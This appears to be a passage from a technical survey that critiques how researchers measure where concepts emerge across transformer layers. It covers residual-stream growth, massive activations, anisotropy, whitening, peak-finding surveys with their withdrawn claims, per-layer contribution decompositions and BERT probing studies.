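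Csordás and colleagues then measured Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths word problems. The size of the layers' contributions relative to the residual stream was steady through the first half of the network and dropped sharply near the middle, especially for the attention blocks. It rose again in the last few layers. The raw distance between two classes could therefore rise there only because these layers make larger contributions overall.

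The direction of the layers' contributions also changed at the middle of the network. Through most of the first half, the layers' outputs pointed partly against the existing stream, so on balance they erased some of its content. In the second half, they pointed partly along the stream and strengthened its content. This alone might lengthen an early difference between classes in the second half. The measurement cannot confirm that, because it compares each output with the whole stream, and a large offset shared by all texts could account for most of the alignment.

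Another explanation is that growth is useful to the model. A block receives only a rescaled copy of the stream, so it has little information about how large a vector it would need to cancel old information there. It is easier to write new information at a larger scale, which then overshadows the old. Measurements on GPT-2 XL fit part of this account. The stream grows much faster than it would if the blocks' outputs were unrelated to its direction. The MLP blocks in layers 30 to 43 also produce increasingly large outputs from random inputs of constant size, so at least some of the growth is built into the weights. It is still a guess that the growth serves to overshadow old information, and the erasing that Csordás and colleagues found in the first half of Llama's layers suggests that cancelling is not so difficult.

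### Massive activations

Individual values in the residual stream can grow far more than the stream as a whole. Sun and colleagues named these values massive activations in 2024, and *LayerRoPE* reports that they exceed 3,000 times the mean. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer in Qwen3-4B. Before that layer, the activations of all tokens are similar in size. In that layer, unusually large weights in the normalisation step and the MLP block amplify the first token's vector, and the residual stream carries the result through the later layers.

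This jump can look like a concept if researchers average activations over all the tokens in a text. Suppose one dimension has a value of 10,000 at the first token of every text and is near zero at all other tokens. Its average is about 500 in a text of 20 tokens and 400 in a text of 25. If the texts with the concept have 20 tokens and those without it have 25, the class means differ by about 100 in that dimension. The difference appears abruptly at the layer that creates the massive activation and persists in later layers, as it would if the model had computed the concept there. Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving the first token out of the average or by using only the last token's activations.

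*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) argues that a single coordinate can become very large without much effect on the next block, because that block's input depends far more on the stream's direction than on its length. That reasoning holds when the whole stream grows evenly, but a coordinate that outgrows the others also changes the direction. If it reaches 1,000 while the other coordinates have a combined length of 100, rescaling makes them about ten times smaller than they would otherwise be. The harm is probably limited because the first token usually carries little information about the rest of the text.

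Massive activations are hard to prevent by changing a model's architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected channel that held only the answer. The same kind of outlier formed inside the new channel, again at the first token. Pressure to keep most of the channel's values at zero made the outlier stronger.

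### The dispute over anisotropy

Ethayarajh (2019) measured the anisotropy of a layer as the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen tokens. In the last layer of GPT-2, the vectors of almost any two words pointed in nearly the same direction. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a few dimensions were responsible. They sampled 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and split each cosine into the contributions of the 768 dimensions. In layer 11 of XLNet, the average cosine was 0.98, and one dimension supplied 99.6% of it. In the last layer, the largest such dimension had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about zero.

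A constant offset of this kind cancels in a difference of means, but these dimensions also varied widely from token to token. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the most influential dimension and checked whether the same pairs of tokens still looked similar. In layer 11 of BERT, cosines computed from the other 767 dimensions explained less than 5% of the variation in the original cosines. Euclidean distances gave similar results. In the early layers of all four models they studied, no small set of dimensions had such a large effect. Distances can therefore reflect most of the space in early layers but only a few dimensions in late ones.

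Timkey and van Schijndel set each dimension to zero in turn and measured how much the models' predicted probabilities changed. The largest changes generally came from dimensions other than those that dominated the cosines. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* reports a related result for 18 newer models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, in which the direction that favours the predicted token was almost perpendicular to the directions with the most variance.

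Uneven dimensions also created a false trend across layers in earlier studies. Similarities between word vectors agreed with human judgements in early layers but hardly at all in the last ones, which suggested that later layers represented word meaning less well. When Timkey and van Schijndel standardised the activations by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, the agreement persisted across all layers.

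Researchers disagreed about the cause of anisotropy. Some attributed it to rare words, arguing that training keeps pushing these words' vectors in a common direction, which shifts the whole space. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tested this on models that read characters or bytes and so have no rare words in their vocabulary. These models were also anisotropic, in some cases more so than ordinary ones. Speech models had average cosines of at least 0.2 in every layer.

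Godey and colleagues suggest that attention itself is the cause. When they added a shared offset to the inputs of an untrained transformer block, its attention concentrated on fewer tokens. In training snapshots of BERT, similar offsets developed inside the attention blocks as their attention became more selective. They propose that training rewards selective attention and that the offsets are a side effect. The snapshots fit this account, but they would also fit one in which the offsets came first. Calling anisotropy "inherent" also goes too far, because MiT, one of the image transformers they tested, had almost none.

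Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, find that the large Pythia models spread their representations evenly around the origin. Transformer language models therefore don't have to be anisotropic, though most may still tend to be. They attribute the evenness to the final layer normalisation, which training adjusts to produce it. The residual stream in earlier layers, where most layer curves are measured, could still be uneven.

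More recent work treats anisotropy less as a defect. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) note that some older conclusions rest on unreliable measures, and that a perfectly even space does not always suit a model that has to keep clusters apart. They also suggest that the dominant directions may mostly reflect grammar and word frequency. In Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the input vectors of frequent words moved less during training than those of rare words, with a correlation of about −0.5 between frequency and movement. In the EuroBERT models, the relationship was weak or absent.

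If the dominant directions reflect grammar and word frequency, small differences in wording could strongly affect a mean-difference vector. For example, if the deceptive texts use slightly rarer words than the honest ones, the two sets of activations might differ mainly along those directions.

### What whitening recovers

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) show in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* how much uneven variance can hide the differences between classes. They gave Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts text, sound and images, 375 samples that expressed anger, calm, fear, joy or sadness. At each layer, they averaged each sample's activations over all tokens to get one 3,584-dimensional vector, then assigned the sample to the emotion with the nearest class mean. Accuracy was 24% to 40% with raw activations, compared with 20% for guessing, and rose above 90% after whitening.

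Wang and colleagues explain that one or two high-variance directions dominated all five class means in the raw space. Such a direction does not harm a nearest-mean classifier if the means are exactly equal along it. But with few samples per class, the estimated means will differ there by chance, and the large variance makes these differences big enough to hide the real ones between emotions.

The size of the improvement could be misleading, because there were far fewer samples than dimensions. If researchers whiten such data and then classify the same samples, every sample ends up equally far from every other. Each sample is included in its own class mean, which brings that mean slightly closer to it, so the classifier would score 100% even with randomly assigned labels. Wang and colleagues tested their probes on held-out samples, using five-fold cross-validation. The rise to 90% is strong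 evidence if the nearest-mean classifier was also tested on held-out samples and the whitening did not use those samples.

Nearest-mean accuracy on raw activations can also rise between two layers merely because the variance along a high-variance direction shrinks, even if the emotions are equally distinct at both layers.

### A distance curve that rises with depth

In *CLUE*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) use class means to judge whether a model has solved a problem correctly. For each solution, they subtract the activations at the start of the model's written reasoning from those at the end, at every layer. They average these differences separately over 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions to competition maths problems. They classify a new solution as correct if its differences are closer to the average for correct solutions than to the average for incorrect ones.

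Liang and colleagues also plot the distance between the two averages at each layer. This distance rises with depth in all their models and usually peaks in the final layers. They conclude that deeper layers hold more explicit and separable signals of correctness.

Growth in activations across layers would produce a rising curve by itself, because it enlarges the change from the start to the end of the reasoning along with everything else. One of the tested models, a DeepSeek model, is a further-trained version of Qwen3-8B-Base. Dhor and Chen found that the residual stream of Qwen3-8B-Base lengthens by a factor of 4.4. Sampling noise matters much less. With 10,000 independent solutions per class, it would add only about 0.014 to the normalised separation. The true figure is somewhat higher because up to 32 solutions came from the same problem.

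Dividing the distance between the class averages at each layer by the spread within the classes would separate the two explanations. If the result stayed flat, growth would be enough to explain the rise. One could also classify solutions using one layer at a time and compare the accuracies, since uniform growth cannot change which class average a solution is nearer to. The test problems should be new, because otherwise the classifier could succeed by recognising easy problems, which contribute most of the correct solutions, instead of correct reasoning.

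Growth cannot explain some of Liang and colleagues' evidence. They projected the activations at a shallow, a middle and the final layer onto the two directions with the most variance. Correct and incorrect solutions overlapped in the shallow layer, began to separate in the middle one and formed compact clusters in the last. Stretching both groups of points would not reduce their overlap, so something besides length must have changed. However, these plots would miss a clear separation along a third direction, so the shallow layers may hold more information about correctness than the plots show.

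The method also works as a classifier, at least for the weakest model. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, it correctly classified 80.9% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions as right or wrong. GPT-4o, shown only the final answers, scored 58.6%. About 45% of these solutions were correct, so calling every one wrong would have scored 55%. For a 4-billion-parameter model the method scored 81.1%, but 79% of that model's solutions were correct, so accepting all of them would have scored almost as well, though the method did identify about half of the wrong ones.

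With 64 solutions per problem to choose from, the method raised the smaller model's final accuracy on the same competition from 56.7% with a simple majority vote to 70.0%, a gain of four problems out of 30.

These scores show that the activations contain information about correctness, but not that the deepest layers contain most of it. The classifier averages raw distances over all layers, so layers whose activations have larger norms count for more. If distances are ten times larger in the last layer than in the first, the last layer has ten times the influence on the classification, even if it separates correct from incorrect solutions no better.

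## Surveys of normalised separation curves across models

Normalised separation divides the separation between classes by the spread within them, so uniform growth in the activations cannot explain a peak. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) reports a search for such peaks in 35 models. A companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), tracks the direction of the mean-difference vector from layer to layer. Henry published both papers in May 2026 and replaced them in August with second versions, which withdraw many of the original claims.

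### Finding the peaks

The 35 models come from eight families and have between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. Henry first studied seven concepts: credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 250 pairs of contrasting texts for each concept, and Henry measured the activations at the last token. *Geometric Evolution Maps* covers 17 concepts in 29 models without instruction tuning, 493 combinations in all. Its texts come from 14 language models, and Henry kept a pair only if all the models that contributed to it agreed on the label.

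A program then looks for peaks in each curve. It ignores any peak that rises above the neighbouring dips by less than 0.5% of the curve's maximum. It merges peaks when the dip between them is shallower than 3% of the maximum, and cuts the curve at the lowest point of each remaining dip. Henry calls each region a Concept Allocation Zone. Every layer belongs to a region, and even a steadily rising curve gets one, so being in a region is not evidence that a layer does anything for the concept.

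Henry found an average of 2.2 regions per combination across the 493 combinations, and 77% had more than one. The count depends on lenient thresholds, which Henry has not checked against known concept boundaries. In a curve with a maximum of 1.17, a dip of 0.035 is enough to split one region into two. The count also depends on the texts. The first version of *The Concept Allocation Zone* reported an average of 3.4.

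Henry's worked example is GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Negation has its main peak at layer 13, temporal order at 21, certainty and moral valence at 23, sentiment at 24, causation at 25 and credibility at 45. The credibility peak reaches 1.17, which is too high for sampling noise to explain, since the noise floor with 250 unpaired texts per class would be about 0.09. But the late peak has several possible causes. Credible and non-credible texts may become more distinct there, variance unrelated to credibility may shrink, or the model may be about to output different words after the two kinds of text.

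Henry read only the last token, so some late peaks may mark the arrival of information that the model computed at other token positions in much earlier layers. In the restaurant model, layer 6 computed the verdict, but a survey of the answer position would not find it before layer 24.

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) show in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* how much the choice of token can matter. They scored each token by its activation along a concept's direction. On texts labelled with emotions, detectors reached an F1 score of 0.21 using the last token and 0.45 using the most strongly activated tokens, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses.

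Their layer curve also has a different shape. For each concept, they measured the share of its tokens that scored higher than 98% of unrelated tokens. Uniform growth in the scores cannot affect this share. In a set of labelled images, the share rose through the early layers and levelled off in the middle ones at about 0.4 on average, so the curve has an onset but no meaningful peak layer.

### A direction that changes with depth

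A concept's peak layers differ in the direction of the mean-difference vector as well as in its length. Henry compared the directions at the shallow and deep peaks in 34 combinations with more than one peak. Each concept's average cosine was between 0.12 and 0.41, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. The first version described an abrupt transition between two encodings of the same concept. Henry withdrew this claim after finding that dips in separation do not reliably coincide with rapid changes of direction, so the two peaks may belong to one direction that turns gradually.

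Henry also compared the vectors at the first and last layers of each region. Their average cosine, ignoring sign, was 0.285, or an angle of 73 degrees. To estimate the noise floor, Henry split the set of text pairs in half and computed a vector from each half at the same layer. In seven models, the two vectors had an average cosine of 0.970.

The contrast between 0.285 and 0.970 somewhat overstates the rotation, because Henry measured the noise floor at peak layers, where the vector is easiest to estimate, and the first layer of a region is noisier. Still, noise alone is unlikely to explain the low cosine. If the true direction never changed, a cosine of 0.285 would require entry vectors so noisy that estimates from two halves of the texts had a cosine of only about 0.04. That is conceivable for the 45% of regions that begin at the very start of a network, where separation can be close to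 zero, but much less plausible for the rest.

The average also depends on how the program divides the curve into regions, because the vector can rotate more across a wider region. The largest change in direction between neighbouring layers mostly avoids this problem. It averaged 0.38 on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means a right angle.

The mean-difference vector can rotate even if the model keeps the earlier direction. Suppose the difference between the classes is 1 unit long when a region begins, and later blocks add a perpendicular difference 3.4 units long. The cosine between the old and new vectors is then 1/√(1 + 3.4²) ≈ 0.28, although the original difference is still there in full. The added difference could refine the same concept or reflect something else that differs between the texts, such as the likely next word.

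*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) also reports directions that change with depth. Most of its steering directions became nearly perpendicular to their earlier versions within the range of layers it studied, though one, for a risk-taking persona, kept a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 over 14 to 16 layers. The relations among the directions were more stable, and directions that resembled each other at one layer also did so at others. Two concepts should therefore be compared at the same layer, since averaging each direction over many layers first can hide their relationship.

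*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found more agreement between depths. In Gemma-3 12B, steering vectors from different datasets, each taken at its own selected layer, had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91, except for a vector from layer 3. In the paper's other comparisons, the vectors that failed to align also came from early layers (1 to 7). This is compatible with Henry's result if much of the rotation happens early, or if the later layers in the 2026 paper were close together.

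A direction can also steer the model when added at a layer where the model does not normally use it. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) found that layers near layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B have features similar to a key layer-28 feature, and that the similarity falls with distance. Yet adding the layer-28 vector at earlier layers steered the model about as strongly as adding it at layer 28, because the residual stream carries the vector forward to the layers that respond to it.

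Conversely, different directions can have similar effects. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studied steering vectors for reasoning, trained separately at each layer. An early vector's effect on a later layer was not aligned with that layer's own vector. But at the end of the network, the average effects of the vectors from all layers except the last had pairwise cosines of at least 0.75. A low cosine between two layers' vectors is therefore weak evidence that the layers represent different concepts.

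Henry expected shallow peaks to reflect individual words and deep peaks to reflect combinations of words. To test this, Henry compared the directions at both peaks with the embeddings of related words, such as "reliable" for credibility. The cosine similarities were about 0.02 at both depths. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) instead searched the entire vocabulary for the closest match. Steering vectors from early layers closely resembled a token embedding in a Llama model but not in a Qwen model. Shallow directions may be tied to particular words in some models, though not necessarily to words a researcher would think of.

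### How far the peaks move

If layer curves show how transformers build concepts in general, the curves for different concepts should peak in a similar order across models. Henry tested this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orderings agree on every pair of concepts and 0 when they disagree on as many pairs as they agree on. The first version of the analysis compared each model with the average ordering and reported a median tau of 0.473, with all 26 models above zero. When Henry recomputed it for 29 models, the median fell to 0.05, and 12 models were below zero. The typical model then agreed with the average ordering on 11 of the 21 pairs formed by the seven concepts. Henry could not reproduce the first analysis because its published description was incomplete.

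Much of the drop comes from the rule for choosing the main peak when a curve has several. The value of 0.05 uses the region with the highest composite score, which combines the peak's height above its neighbouring dips, the region's width, and the share of total variance along a single direction. If the main peak is instead the tallest, the median tau is 0.43.

The simpler rule is closer to what most researchers mean by a peak layer, and the composite score can change because of one high-variance dimension unrelated to the concept. The tau of 0.43 is therefore arguably the better estimate. A larger analysis by Henry, with 17 concepts, found a similar 0.404 using the tallest peak. At that level of agreement, about 30% of concept pairs still come in the opposite order. Some agreement is also automatic if each model contributes to the average ordering it is compared with. With 29 random orderings,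 tau would still average about 0.1.

Broad categories may be more stable than individual concepts. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad et al. (2022) clustered the activations of seven models and matched the clusters to known linguistic categories. Word-level categories such as affixes dominated the lower layers, while syntactic relations were better represented in the middle and higher layers. In Henry's larger analysis, concepts also ran roughly from syntactic at shallow depths to behavioural at deep ones. The two methods differ enough that a shared flaw probably doesn't explain the agreement.

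The layer at which an individual concept peaks depends on the texts as well as the model. Henry compared the original texts with the larger pool from 14 language models on four models. The order of broad categories stayed the same, but peak depths shifted by a median of 9.4 percentage points, or four to five layers in a 48-layer model. The credibility peak in GPT-2 XL moved much further, from layer 29 to layer 45, when Henry rebuilt the original dataset with a full 250 pairs.

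Some of the texts also contrast the wrong things. Human raters checked ten of the newer pairs for moral valence and passed none, because the texts meant to be morally neutral were immoral. A classifier separates moral from immoral texts just as easily as moral from neutral ones, so the layer curve doesn't reveal the mistake. Henry also found that about 72% of the pairs for exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data, had their labels swapped. Their mean-difference vector would point the opposite way and be 44% as long as the correct one (0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44). Henry's cosines ignore sign, so this error could look like a weak concept. Henry corrected the labels before computing the results in the second version.

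### Moving past the peak

*Geometric Evolution Maps* proposes the handoff layer, the first layer after a region ends, as an alternative to the peak layer. If the direction rotates within a region and then settles, a vector taken after the rotation should represent the concept better. Henry tested this by ablation, removing the concept's direction at the peak of every region in one run and at every handoff layer in another. Ablating at the handoff layers left less separation in the last layer in 341 of 493 combinations (69%).

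Depth alone could produce this result. After an ablation, later blocks can add the difference between the classes back, and a deeper ablation leaves fewer blocks to do so. The deepest region always ends at the last layer, so it has no next layer to use as the handoff. For that region, the handoff run therefore includes an ablation at the layer where Henry measures the outcome.

To control for depth, Henry repeated the comparison with layers at nearly the same depth as the handoff layers. With equal numbers of ablations on each side, the handoff layers won in 263 of 493 combinations (53%), which is consistent with chance, so Henry withdrew the claim that the handoff layer has an advantage of its own. In an earlier version of this control, the handoff layers won in 94.5% of cases on the latest run, but that version compared an average of 2.57 ablations with a single ablation that was also much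 shallower on average.

The corrected control cannot show that rotation is irrelevant, because it used the closest available layer, usually a neighbour of the handoff layer, where the direction may have settled almost as much. However, a direct test of reading the concept also found little difference between the peak and handoff layers. Henry used mean-difference vectors from both layers to classify new texts in six models. The average AUROC differed by 0.0055, and the confidence interval included zero.

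The evidence that directions settle is also weaker than it first appeared. Henry's stability score is the cosine between the direction at the end of a region and the direction at the handoff layer. In 493 of the 1,091 regions (45%), the end layer and the handoff layer are both the last layer, so the score is 1 by construction. Without those regions, the average falls from 0.906 to 0.828, and only about half of the scores exceed 0.85. The score also covers only a single step, so it cannot show that the direction stays stable through the rest of the network.

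Mean-difference vectors can also miss concepts that a probe detects easily. Across 102 concept-model combinations, the vectors averaged an AUROC of 0.965 on new texts, compared with 0.998 for a logistic-regression probe at the same layer. The vectors matched the probe in most cases but did much worse for deception, threat severity, causation and authorization. For the last three, the probe performed about as well as it did on other concepts, so a low separation score would reflect the limits of the measure more than those of the layer.

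### Circularity in the ablations

Henry also used ablation as evidence that the regions matter to the model, and Henry concedes that this evidence is partly circular. Let u be the mean-difference vector v rescaled to length 1. Removing u from every activation changes the difference between the class means to

v − (v·u)u = v − v = 0

Separation at that layer must therefore fall to zero, regardless of what the two sets of texts have in common or how little the model uses their difference. Only the effect on later layers can be informative.

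Henry reports that, across 472 combinations, removing the concept's direction at the handoff layer reduced separation in the last layer by an average of 66.3%, while removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. This rules out the possibility that removing any direction would have the same effect, but a random direction in thousands of dimensions has almost no overlap with v, so it is a weak control. In the first version, Henry also treated the ratio between the two reductions as a measure of how specific the direction was, but later withdrew that interpretation because the ratio roughly doubles whenever the number of dimensions doubles.

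Comparing ablations at peaks with ablations elsewhere adds another bias, because Henry selected the peaks for their high separation. Even in regions with low scores, 98% of ablations reduced separation by more than 20 percentage points, compared with 28% at layers far from any peak. The ratio between these rates falls to 1.7 with a threshold of 5 points and rises to 20 with a threshold of 50 points.

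A measure of the model's output would avoid both problems. Henry describes a pilot in which ablating the concept directions affected next-token predictions in a direction-specific way in 27 of 28 models. But ablating them at the peak did not have a significantly larger effect than ablating them at a matched control layer. The directions therefore have some influence on the output, but the pilot gives no evidence that this influence is greatest at the peak. The pilot tested one layer at a time, so it could have missed a concept spread over several layers.

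A failed ablation can be equally hard to interpret. In Gemma-2-2b, Henry found that vectors from two halves of the texts had a cosine of only 0.760. Removing the estimated direction left a classifier's AUROC on new texts almost unchanged at about 0.95, while the same procedure in GPT-2 lowered it from 0.995 to 0.64. Gemma spreads each concept over more dimensions, so 250 pairs are too few to estimate the direction well, and a weak effect is not evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

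### The seven predictions

Before the full analysis, Henry published seven predictions about the regions. The first version reported one as supported and another as partially supported, but the second version confirms none of the seven.

| Prediction | Result with seven concepts |
|---|---|
| Ablation in the middle of a region removes a concept with the least damage to other abilities | Not supported; in the Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, damage was lowest in late layers |
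| Concepts come in a consistent order across models | Not supported; median tau 0.05 |
| More abstract concepts have wider regions | Exploratory; a correlation of 0.294, using only six concepts and Henry's own ranking of abstractness |
| Separation declines more after the peak when a concept's words have similar unembedding vectors | Not testable, because it assumed a single peak |
| Directions from matching depths align best across models | Deferred until a study with suitable controls |
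| Shallow peaks reflect words and deep peaks reflect combinations | Not supported; neither matched the embeddings of related words |
| The number of peaks depends on model family, not size | Undecided; too few models to rule out an effect of size |

In a larger analysis of 17 concepts, Henry rates the first three predictions as partially supported. The predictions are also less independent of the data than their early publication suggests, because Henry had already seen curves with several peaks and designed the detector partly around them. A fair test would need models and texts that were not used to design the detector.

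## Measuring what each layer adds instead of what it carries forward

Henry's curves, like most layer curves, plot scores for the residual stream after each layer. A high score at layer 24 therefore includes anything the first 23 layers wrote that later layers didn't cancel. To find which layers produced a difference between two classes of text, researchers can instead score what each layer adds.

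### The sum behind a mean-difference vector

Because the stream is a running sum and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, the mean-difference vector splits into a starting term and one term per block:

v(L) = v(0) + Σ [Δa(ℓ) + Δm(ℓ)], summed over layers ℓ = 1 to L

Here v(0) is the difference between the classes' mean embeddings. Δa(ℓ) is the mean output of layer ℓ's attention block on texts with the concept minus its mean output on texts without it, and Δm(ℓ) is the same difference for the MLP block. The equation is exact, so if the measured terms don't add up to v(L), the code has a bug. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) divides the attention term among the parallel attention heads in each block.

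The starting term v(0) depends on which token researchers read. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, used pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." and took the activations at the full stop. Both sentences have the same token there, so v(0) is zero and any difference between them must come from the blocks. Without the full stop, the last token was the answer itself, and the embeddings alone gave an average AUROC of 0.534 across six models.

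To express the contributions as numbers, take the vector u of length 1 that points along v(L), and project every term onto it. The projections add up to the length of v(L). Positive ones lengthen the vector and negative ones shorten it. In the following invented six-layer model, every contribution lies along one line:

| Layer | Attention adds | MLP adds | Total difference | Spread along v | d-prime |
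|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The raw difference is largest at layers 3 and 4, but most of it came from layer 2, and layer 4 adds nothing. A layer that adds nothing can at most tie for the largest difference, but it can have the single highest d-prime if the spread falls there, as it does at layer 4 in this model.

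Layer 5 halves the total by cancelling 2 of the 3 units that layer 2 wrote. Its MLP output differs between the classes by as much as layer 2's does, so if either layer 4 or layer 5 is doing something with the concept, it is layer 5. On a layer curve, however, layer 5 would look like the point where the model stops using the concept.

A negative contribution may also not be specific to the concept. Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B tend to add vectors that point partly against the existing stream. A block that subtracts a tenth of the whole stream also subtracts a tenth of v, whatever the concept. If every layer instead multiplies the stream by 1.045, the contributions to v are positive and rise from 4.5% of its original length in the first layer to 36% in the 48th, though no layer adds anything new. So the decomposition still needs a correction for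 scale, and a contribution is only interesting if it differs from what the block does to the stream in general.

Vicidomini applied this kind of accounting to 14 models from six families, using the main direction of the paired true-false differences instead of their mean. At the layer where truth was easiest to read, attention contributed more along this direction than the MLP did. One block later, the MLP's contribution pointed against it. Some decline in readability is inevitable after a peak, but noise or a change of direction could also have caused it. Vicidomini therefore removed the component parallel to the truth direction. Readability recovered in 17 of 18 tests, while removing a random direction changed nothing, which favours cancellation as the explanation.

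### What the sum leaves out

If v rotates between layers, a block's share depends on the reference direction. Suppose one block writes a difference of (3, 0) and a later block writes (0, 4). The total is 5 units long, and the blocks' projections onto it are 1.8 and 3.2 units. But the later block contributes nothing along the direction of the earlier vector. Both measurements are correct, so it helps to report the length of each contribution as well as its projection.

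The sum also describes the stream, but the next block receives a normalised copy of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that most of layer normalisation can be absorbed into neighbouring weights, which leaves a single scaling factor. This factor differs from text to text, so researchers measuring contributions to a block's actual input have to rescale each text's contributions before averaging. In BERT, a 2018 model from Google that fills in missing words, normalisation changes the stream itself after every block, so the plain sum doesn't hold.

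A block can add a large amount to the mean-difference vector v without adding new information. If a later block copies an existing signal for the concept along with its noise, v doubles in length but a probe becomes no more accurate.

The most serious gap is that decomposing one token position misses what the model computed at others. At the answer position in the restaurant model, the decomposition attributes everything to the attention block in layer 24, which only copied the verdict from the full stop. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing matched runs at every position, separately for attention and MLP outputs. This shows whether a distinction first appears at the differing token or at a later one that attends to it. Punctuation deserves particular attention because Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) found that in several layers of GPT-2, punctuation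 tokens were both necessary and sufficient to preserve the model's performance, though results differed markedly in other models.

### The order of layers in BERT

Researchers were crediting layers with improvements well before mean-difference vectors became common. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, probed the 24-layer version of BERT for eight kinds of linguistic information. Since information can be spread over several layers, they trained a series of probes, each of which could use a weighted sum of all layers up to ℓ. They then credited layer ℓ with the improvement over the previous probe:

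Δ(ℓ) = Score(layers 0 to ℓ) − Score(layers 0 to ℓ−1)

Each task's "expected layer" was the average of the layer numbers, weighted by these improvements. Parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Traditional language software performs these steps in the same order. Individual sentences could depart from it. In a sentence about a player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto a place, and relabelled it an organisation only after identifying it as the thing being smoked.

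This method averages over layers, which can hide where the gains occur. A task that gains 10 points at layer 1 and 2 points at layer 20 has an expected layer of 4.2, although it gains nothing there. A task with equal gains at all 24 layers has an expected layer of 12.5. A high expected layer may therefore mean that the gains are spread out rather than late.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, showed that this matters for the published result. The expected layers correlated with the traditional order (r = 0.93), but a measure of how unevenly the gains were distributed, which does not depend on the order of the layers, also correlated with it (r = −0.87). The largest gain came in the first four layers for every task, and in the first layer for six of the eight. Tenney and colleagues' other measure, the average layer that a probe relied on when it had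 access to all of them, correlated only weakly with the traditional order (r = 0.32, p = 0.44).

Niu and colleagues then built a probe that learns, for each sentence, how much to rely on each layer and each token. They trained it on ten tasks with 20 random seeds. The layers it relied on most agreed moderately with an order from surface features through syntax to meaning (Kendall's tau of 0.50). Without the surface tasks, such as sentence length, tau fell to 0.13. The layer it relied on most also varied with the sentence and the random seed, while the token was mostly stable. To detect tense, for example, the probe relied on the verb at nearly every layer. The evidence still supports the pipeline's claim that surface features are easiest to find in low layers, but it doesn't separate syntax from meaning by layer.

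Ranking layers by the effect of removing information gives yet another order. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) deleted a linguistic property from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. When the input words were visible, deleting part-of-speech information hurt prediction most at layer 11, although a probe could read that information with over 80% accuracy at every layer.

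### Conditioning on what was already there

Parts of speech are a difficult case because the word alone usually determines the tag. Tenney and colleagues' probes got 89% of tags right from the embeddings alone. Accuracy falls as deeper layers retain less information about the original word, even if those layers use context to resolve the ambiguous cases.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, separated the two effects. They gave one probe the embedding B together with the layer's activation h, gave another the embedding with zeros in place of h, and took the difference:

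Score([B, h]) − Score([B, 0])

With conditional probing, a layer's score no longer drops when the layer discards information that the embedding already provides. Under the usual comparison, part-of-speech information in RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, appeared to decay in later layers. With conditional probing, only the information available from the embedding decayed, and the information that depends on context persisted much deeper. In ELMo, an older model with two contextual layers, the first layer's advantage on coarse part-of-speech tags fell from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. Conditioning made no difference for named entities and sentiment in RoBERTa. So parts of speech appeared early in the pipeline partly because word identity fades in later layers.

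The embedding is a fixed baseline, so conditional probing still credits layer 20 with what layer 3 worked out. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, used the preceding layer instead:

gain(ℓ) = Accuracy([h(ℓ), h(ℓ−1)]) − Accuracy(h(ℓ−1))

In a model whose blocks only add to the stream, the difference h(ℓ) − h(ℓ−1) is exactly what layer ℓ added, and a linear probe given both states can compute it. The gain therefore measures whether the layer's own output helps a probe that already has the previous state. This is only approximately true for BERT because of its normalisation, and Kunz and Kuhlmann used a small nonlinear probe rather than a linear one.

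They tested seven BERT models, each trained on a different language. One pair of tasks compared words with their usual part of speech to words with an unusual one, which should need more context. The other asked for the position of a word's grammatical parent or grandparent. Averages over the seven models were as follows:

| Task | Layer with highest accuracy | Layer with largest gain | Share of gains in layers 1–3 |
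|---|---|---|---|
| Usual part of speech | 3.6 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Unusual part of speech | 6.1 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Parent | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61% |

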